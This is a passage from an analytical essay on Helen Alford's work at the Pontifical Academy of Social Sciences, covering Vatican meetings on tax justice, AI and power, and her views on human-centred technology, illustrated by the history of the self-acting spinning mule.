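On 13 February 2025 the Academy partnered with the Independent Commission for the Reform of International Corporate Taxation (ICRICT) to hold a one-day dialogue called "Tax Justice and Solidarity: Towards an Inclusive and Sustainable Common Home". ICRICT campaigns for higher and better-enforced taxes on multinational companies and the very rich. The speakers included Thabo Mbeki, the former president of South Africa, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Gabriel Zucman. Club de Madrid's *Tax Justice and Solidarity* calls the dialogue the first event of its kind at the Vatican.

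The Academy's note for the meeting called tax avoidance by multinationals "one of the most toxic aspects of globalization" (quoted in Catholic News Service, *Taxes should fund solidarity at home and abroad, Cardinal Parolin says*). Companies usually avoid tax by moving profits on paper. Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 million in a country that taxes profits at 30 per cent, so it should owe $30 million. If a subsidiary in a tax haven owns the company's brand and charges $80 million a year to use it, only $20 million of profit stays in the country, and the tax falls to $6 million.

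ICRICT recommends a global minimum tax of 25 per cent, which would add $20 million in tax on the profit in the haven. It also wants tax authorities to treat a multinational as a single company. Payments between parts of the company would then not affect its total profit, although governments would still have to agree on how to divide that profit.

Alford told Tulloch (2025), in *Vatican hosts international dialogue on tax reform*, that the present tax system is more than a hundred years old and cannot deal with a globalised economy. According to CESR, a human rights organisation that took part in the meeting, she said there that tax havens bring about "the silent exploitation of the most vulnerable". Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, told participants that companies and individuals have a moral duty to pay their fair share, and that rich countries have a duty to spend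 some of the money on aid.

No agreement or joint declaration appears in any of these accounts. ICRICT published a report on tax and gender about three weeks later, but that was its own work. The speakers quoted in the accounts broadly agreed with each other, and none is quoted defending tax competition between countries, for example on the ground that it restrains governments from taxing too much. Alliance Sud, a Swiss development organisation, wrote that Donald Trump hovered over the meeting, implying that the people who most needed persuading were elsewhere.

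Alford defended such meetings by pointing to the trouble at the UN and similar bodies. She said officials can raise ideas at the Academy that they would find "very difficult" to talk about elsewhere. Irene Ovonji-Odida, an ICRICT commissioner, said at the dialogue that some intractable issues "can only be discussed at the UN". They may both be right, since officials can speak more freely in a Vatican villa, where nothing they say commits their governments, but for the same reason they cannot settle anything there. Mbeki was counting on the UN convention on tax co-operation, which governments had already agreed to negotiate.

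### "Digital Rerum Novarum"

In October 2025 the Academy and Notre Dame Law School in the United States held a two-day seminar at the Vatican called "Digital Rerum Novarum: Artificial Intelligence for Peace, Social Justice, and Integral Human Development". The title refers to the 1891 encyclical on industrial labour. About fifty people from universities, think tanks and technology companies discussed how to regulate AI and how it affects education, work and the environment, according to Turner in *Pope Leo’s AI Moment*.

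Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor and member of the Academy, was one of the seminar's main organisers. He thought the Church's principles were sound but too general to apply easily to new technology. John Paul II had founded the Academy to deal with almost exactly this problem. Carozza and his colleagues had begun planning the seminar before Leo became pope in May 2025. After Leo made AI one of his main concerns, the seminar became more important than anyone had planned.

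Some of the discussion would have been familiar to Alford from her engineering days. The bioethicist Cory Andrew Labrecque, a member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, said the Church first asks whether a technology replaces "invaluable human acts" or assists them. Lisa Schirch, who teaches peace studies at Notre Dame, described AI systems that summarise what large numbers of people think about a public question. She also proposed ethics ratings for technology platforms, like the safety ratings for cars.

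The participants signed a closing statement. Much of it, including the calls for accuracy, transparency and security, resembles other statements on AI ethics. Its distinctive claim is that religious believers, who number more than six billion, share with companies and governments the duty to keep AI safe and under human control.

Carozza valued the statement but doubted how much it would achieve. He told Turner that there were already many statements on AI, even within the Church, and that each one seemed to start from nothing. He hoped Leo would bring them together in a formal teaching document. *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, came out the following May. The seminar may not have influenced it, since Leo had been speaking about AI since his first days as pope. Turner does not mention Alford, so the seminar is better evidence of her Academy's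 work than of her own.

### The plenary on power

The plenary session of 14–16 April 2026 can be linked to her more directly. In *Message of the Holy Father on the occasion of the Plenary Session*, Leo XIV (2026) thanked her for choosing its theme, "The Uses of Power: Legitimacy, Democracy and the Rewriting of the International Order". Such thanks are partly a courtesy, and she may well have consulted the members, who have a say in the programme. Still, this is the clearest public evidence of a decision she has made as president.

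The meeting started from disappointment that democracy had not spread around the world as easily as many people expected in the late twentieth century. According to Sunday Examiner's *Pontifical academy reflects on power, democracy, and a changing world* (2026), that expectation has given way to a more uncertain picture.

Leo's message treated power as a means to the common good. He argued that authority is legitimate when people use it with wisdom and virtue, regardless of their economic or technological strength. He valued democracy because citizens take part in it and can replace their rulers peacefully. But he warned that without a moral foundation it can become a tyranny of the majority or a mask for the rule of economic and technological elites. He extended the argument to relations between states, and repeated earlier popes' calls for a universal authority limited by subsidiarity,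 which would leave to nations what they can do well themselves.

Almost any government will claim to rule wisely, so if legitimacy depends on virtue, someone has to judge whether a government meets that test. Leo left this, the hardest part, to the Academy. He asked its members to clarify "the criteria of authentic democracy", which suggests that he did not think his own account was complete.

InfoVaticana's *The Vatican debates the new international order with an academic approach* (2026) objected that the speakers clearly leaned towards progressive academic thinking. The Academy's membership is more mixed, although that does not guarantee a balanced programme. Two months after Alford became president, Francis appointed Tongdong Bai, a Chinese philosopher who wants to correct democracy with Confucian meritocracy, and Tracey Rowland, an Australian theologian known for her work on Benedict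 XVI. In December 2025 Leo added Adrian Pabst, a British specialist in political philosophy, according to InfoVaticana's *Adrian Pabst is appointed ordinary member of the Pontifical Academy* (2025).

A plenary usually results in a volume of *Acta*. The volumes for 2009, 2010 and 2011 each came out the year after the meeting, so on that timetable the 2026 volume would appear in 2027.

### The commission on artificial intelligence

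On 16 May 2026 the Vatican announced an inter-dicasterial commission on AI. Four dicasteries, or Vatican departments, have seats, as do the academies of Social Sciences, of Sciences and for Life. The commission will work on projects concerning AI, including rules for its use within the Holy See, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026).

This goes some way towards the unity Carozza wanted. However, the Pontifical Academy of Theology, which had quietly launched its own observatory on digital technology three months earlier, received no direct invitation to join.

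It is not clear whether Alford represents her Academy on the commission. As president she would be an obvious choice, but so would Carozza, and Catholic News Service names only the institutions. In October 2026 the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of AI, held a dialogue between the Vatican and AI scientists. Members of the commission also attended, but Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* does not name the members who attended either.

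## Her views on technology and artificial intelligence

Alford has given her own opinions about AI in only a few places: a talk in Rome in May 2017, two interviews from 2023 and a 2024 Catholic News podcast, *What the Church has to say about the social sciences*. UCLy's 2026 profile also quotes her on technology, but the quotations closely match her 2023 interview with de Carvalho and are probably translated from it. She mostly extends to software the argument she took from Rosenbrock's lightbulb factory, that engineers should design machines around what people can do.

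Alford told de Carvalho that scientists discover the principles of the natural order, while technology is like culture, "something we create". People can therefore create it differently, and nobody has to accept the present form of AI as a fact of nature. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, similarly argues in an interview with Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that AI is not inevitable and reflects deliberate decisions about what to build and who benefits.

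The distinction is a little too neat for AI. Developers train a system on data and then have to find out what it can do, so their work involves some discovery. Leo XIV makes much the same point in the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), describing AI systems as more "cultivated" than "built". Some designs people want may not work. But Alford needs only the weaker claim that more than one workable design exists and somebody chooses between them. Companies do choose what to train a system for and whether its users can see and correct what it is doing.

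Alford says technology can develop along two paths. The technocentric path, which she also calls "monotechnic" (a term from the American historian Lewis Mumford), benefits one group at the expense of the rest. The human-centred path makes an existing way of life "more productive, rich and full", and no group uses it to dominate another.

For example, the same technology could control translators' work or support it. An agency might have a system translate everything, then pay translators by the page to correct its mistakes at whatever speed the system sets. Or it might give them software that finds how others have translated a difficult phrase, stores their own earlier choices and leaves the decision to them.

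### The two spinning machines

Alford's main evidence that investors chose the technocentric path comes from the cotton industry. In the 1770s, she told de Carvalho, a skilled spinner developed a spinning machine. In the 1830s professional engineers developed another for "the owners of the weaving machines, the big capitalists". The machines were equally productive at first but affected their operators very differently, and investors put their money into the later one, which anybody could operate. She told Marroni that its engineer was Richard Roberts, and that his clients wanted a machine that a child could use, or even a monkey.

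Roberts's machine was the self-acting mule, which he patented in 1825 and improved in 1830. He built it to automate the spinning mule that Samuel Crompton of Bolton had finished in 1779, so Crompton's mule is probably the earlier machine. Crompton had spun yarn since boyhood, which fits her description. However, she names the spinning jenny later in the same interview, and Marroni's version dates the earlier machine to 1770, the year James Hargreaves patented the jenny. But Hargreaves was a weaver, and her claim about equal productivity makes sense only for the mule, because a jenny could not have matched the output of Roberts's machine.

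A mule has a long row of spindles on a wheeled carriage. As the carriage rolls away from a set of rollers, it stretches the loose cotton they feed out, and the spindles twist the cotton into yarn. The carriage then returns while the spindles wind up the new length. By the 1820s water or steam power drove the outward run, but a spinner still controlled the return by hand. He pushed the carriage in, guided the yarn with a wire and kept adjusting the speed of the spindles as the yarn built up on them. If he misjudged it, the yarn snapped or tangled. Roberts's mechanism automated the return.

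The history supports Alford's account of what the clients wanted. They owned spinning mills, not weaving machines, and they approached Roberts when their spinners were on strike, hoping for a machine that would free them from skilled men who could stop work.

In a 1979 article on the self-acting mule, the economic historian William Lazonick found that skilled spinners kept their place after the machine arrived. It still needed somebody to adjust it. The spinners also recruited, supervised and paid the piecers, assistants who joined broken threads, and mill owners found this arrangement convenient. By the end of the nineteenth century, the mule spinners had one of the strongest unions in Britain.

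The claim that the machines were equally productive is hard to assess, because productivity depended on the yarn. Self-acting mules did well with coarse yarn fairly early, but mills went on spinning the finest yarn on hand-controlled mules for decades. Investors therefore took much longer to abandon the machine that needed skilled workers than Alford's short version suggests.

The earlier machines also did more damage than she acknowledges. The jenny and Crompton's mule met her definition of good technology by making each spinner far more productive, but this meant the industry needed far fewer spinners for each pound of yarn. Women who had spun at home on wheels lost their work, and crowds broke up Hargreaves's jennies. A machine that supports skill helps its operator but may do nothing for anyone else in the trade.

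The example supports Alford's argument less than she wants, though it does not refute her. Mill owners paid for a machine to remove skill, but the skilled men kept their place because of how the mills organised the work and because the men could bargain. As with factory cells, the equipment alone did not determine the outcome. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks the technocentric path has already won, but it also means better engineering would not be enough.

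### Jobs and skill

Alford said on the podcast that the situation with AI is "just a continuation" of the one since the Industrial Revolution, according to the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales' *President of Pontifical Academy says Artificial Intelligence has to serve humans*. She called such technology "adversarial", a term she took from another thinker, because it takes the skill out of people's jobs and can take the jobs away too. AI differed, in her view, because it seemed to be removing people even from "the intellectual side of things".

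She had been calmer about employment in 2023. She told de Carvalho that steam, electricity and information technology had each destroyed some jobs and created others, and that people had worried every time. She accepted that studies of AI contained "quite pessimistic projections", but thought it might be possible to redirect the technology to make human skill more productive.

The historical pattern offers only limited reassurance, because new jobs may come years later, in other towns and to other people, as happened when hand spinners lost their work. A country could also have full employment in bad jobs, like those at the lightbulb plant. Alford seems to worry more about the quality of jobs than about unemployment.

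Alford praises AI for any task that requires gathering a lot of information to reach the best result. She compares AI to steam power, which lifted what muscles could not. Her example of a good use is the expert system that helps doctors diagnose illnesses, though strictly speaking an expert system is an older kind of program that applies rules taken from specialists. A doctor might have four possible diseases in mind for a patient with a fever and painful joints, and the system might suggest a fifth that the doctor has never seen. The doctor can then examine the patient again for signs of it.

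The same diagnostic software could also leave a doctor approving its answers all day. A doctor who rarely diagnoses patients unaided may get worse at it, and Leo warns in the encyclical that easy answers can weaken people's judgement. Whether diagnostic AI is human-centred therefore depends on how a hospital uses it as well as on its design.

Human-centred AI is harder to define when the system does the whole task. A spinning jenny needed a spinner to operate it, but AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, can write, test and correct a program from a single instruction, given by someone who may not know how to program. Alford made her remarks before such agents were in common use, and in her examples a person always operates the technology.

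People may still direct the agents and judge their work, much as the spinners kept their position partly by managing piecers. This would be skilled work as long as agents make mistakes that only an expert notices. But companies may need fewer such experts as the agents improve. Programmers have also usually learned their trade on the routine jobs that agents now do, so it is unclear how new experts would learn to judge the agents' work.

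Alford could reply that developers chose to aim for this kind of system. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues make that case without theology in *How AI Fails Us* (2021). They argue that under the dominant vision of AI, developers pursue autonomous systems that outperform people and measure success by how well machines replicate humans, and that this vision concentrates power in an engineering elite. They prefer AI that adds to human creativity and co-operation, and they note that this alternative has a long history. The paper supports the claim that another path exists well, but it predates today's agents, so it cannot show that this path would now compete with them on cost.

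### Who would pay for the other path

Alford thinks engineers could build human-centred AI if somebody asked them to. She told de Carvalho that if Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wanted an interface that made a profit and also enhanced human dignity, his engineers could create one, but that is not their objective. Many are leaving because they dislike the work. Others stay because the economic incentives are strong, although they can see the harm social media does to their own children.

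Her remedy is partly religious. She says the Church can give people "a different vision", which might change what they design for, and that engineers under this kind of pressure need grace and prayer. She also says senior people in technology companies appreciate the Church's contribution, though they may not know how to put it into practice.

An executive who shares the vision still has to justify the cost. Suppose an insurance company pays ten claims handlers £30,000 each, or £300,000 a year (the figures are invented). For £100,000 a year, it can buy a system that settles the claims by itself, which saves £200,000. For the same price, it can buy a human-centred system that helps each handler settle twice as many claims. If the number of claims stays the same, the company then needs only five handlers and saves £50,000, a quarter as much, and five people still lose their jobs. The human-centred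 system compares better if the company has a backlog of claims or if the automatic system makes expensive mistakes, but the company cannot count on either.

Different owners might design technology differently. In her 2017 talk, Alford described taxi drivers in Europe and the United States who had formed co-operatives and designed their own apps, at a time when Uber was arguing in court that its drivers were not its employees. Drivers who own their app have little reason to design it against their own interests. She also said that Twitter's shareholders would soon vote on turning the company into a co-operative of its users, though she did not expect the proposal to pass.

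Alford thought digital goods might make shared ownership easier to imagine, because people can copy them at almost no cost and find it hard to see them as private property. But while a drivers' co-operative could afford a taxi app, it could not afford to train a leading AI model. It could rent one and decide how its members use it, which would meet part of what Alford wants.

### Ethical frameworks and a pause

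In 2017 Alford thought that industrial society had produced very capable technologists but not "a similar level of ethical reflection", and she hoped Catholic social teaching could help fill the gap. Her main fear at the time, which drew on the work of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was that people who live surrounded by digital information might come to treat a person as a bundle of characteristics, such as a type of customer or worker. She mentioned AI "taking over from us" only as a subject that had moved from science fiction into the newspapers.

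By December 2024, she said on the podcast, there were "lots and lots" of ethical frameworks, including ones from the European Union and UNESCO. She said people had the tools but had to make sure somebody used them, "and that's where the solidarity comes in". She did not explain how solidarity would make a company obey a framework, but it can work through unions, as it did for the mule spinners, or through legislation. The EU had already gone beyond frameworks that August, when its AI Act, a law backed by fines, came into force.

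Her position on a pause also became firmer. In 2023, De Carvalho asked her about an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Alford neither supported nor opposed the proposal, but talked about discussions at the Vatican and the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 document from the Pontifical Academy for Life that Microsoft and other large companies had signed.

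On the podcast she supported a pause. She said society needs time to understand AI and to take an active part in dealing with it, and "insofar as a pause could be used for that", it would be "a very good thing". By this reasoning, a pause would be of little use if the laboratories stopped work but nobody else did anything. She did not say who would have to stop, for how long or how anyone would check. UCLy's profile says there is "no turning back" on AI and that the real question is what purpose it should serve. That wording is the university's, and it is compatible with her support for a pause, which does not imply wanting to abolish the technology.

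Alford expected "big tech entrepreneurs" to accuse her of opposing technological development. She answered that "it's another kind of development". She favours technology that lets people do more, and added that growth in a human-centred economy is not an end in itself. This is a fair answer to the charge that she dislikes technology, but it leaves out the harm that delay could cause, for example to patients whom a better diagnostic system would have helped. She could reply that a pause on the most powerful models need not stop work on such systems.

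She does not seem to have spoken publicly about AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. The closest she came was her remark on the podcast that AI seems to be taking people "out of governance of things", which reads more naturally as a comment on who makes decisions in society. The 2023 letter raised the loss of control, so her reason for supporting a pause differed from the letter's. In her account, a few people use technology to dominate the rest. But an AI system that nobody could control would endanger the people who built it too, and her argument about skill and investment would not help much.

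### Comparison with *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo's views are closest to Alford's on the loss of skill. In *Magnifica Humanitas* he says that AI often "forces workers to adapt to the speed and demands of machines", and can subject them to automated surveillance and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. This is almost her definition of technocentric development. Like her, he wants systems that put the human person at the centre. He also says that AI is not morally neutral, because every tool embodies choices about what to measure and what to ignore, and tells developers that each design choice "reflects a vision of humanity".

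The resemblance is not evidence that she helped write it. Leo took the passage on skill from *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 Vatican document on AI, and he and Alford both draw on John Paul II's writing about work and Francis's criticism of the "technocratic" mentality.

Leo is more cautious about slowing down than Alford was on the podcast. He defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" at times and says that this does not mean opposing progress, which is close to her own defence. But adoption refers to the use of AI by schools, hospitals and companies, which could slow down while a laboratory kept training more powerful models.

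Bell's *Dignity of Work* separates two harms that Leo describes. AI may make jobs scarcer and less secure, and it may make working conditions worse. Alford talks mostly about conditions, above all skill, whereas Leo writes at length about unemployment. He welcomes technology that relieves people of arduous, repetitive or dangerous tasks, but he says that protecting employment must remain the general rule. The two standards can conflict. The spinning jenny meets Alford's standard because it made skill more productive, but it might well fail Leo's because so many hand spinners lost their work.

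Leo also expects less from companies acting alone. He writes that society can no longer rely solely on the "invisible hand" of the market, and he gives politicians the task of directing technology towards the common good. He wants companies to take "verifiable measures" to protect workers' employment, retraining and participation whenever they introduce AI. The insurance company would then have to show what would happen to its ten claims handlers before it installed either system. If it had to pay to retrain them, replacing all ten would save it less. Competitors in countries without such rules would avoid that expense, which is a good reason for governments to agree on protections internationally, as Leo asks.
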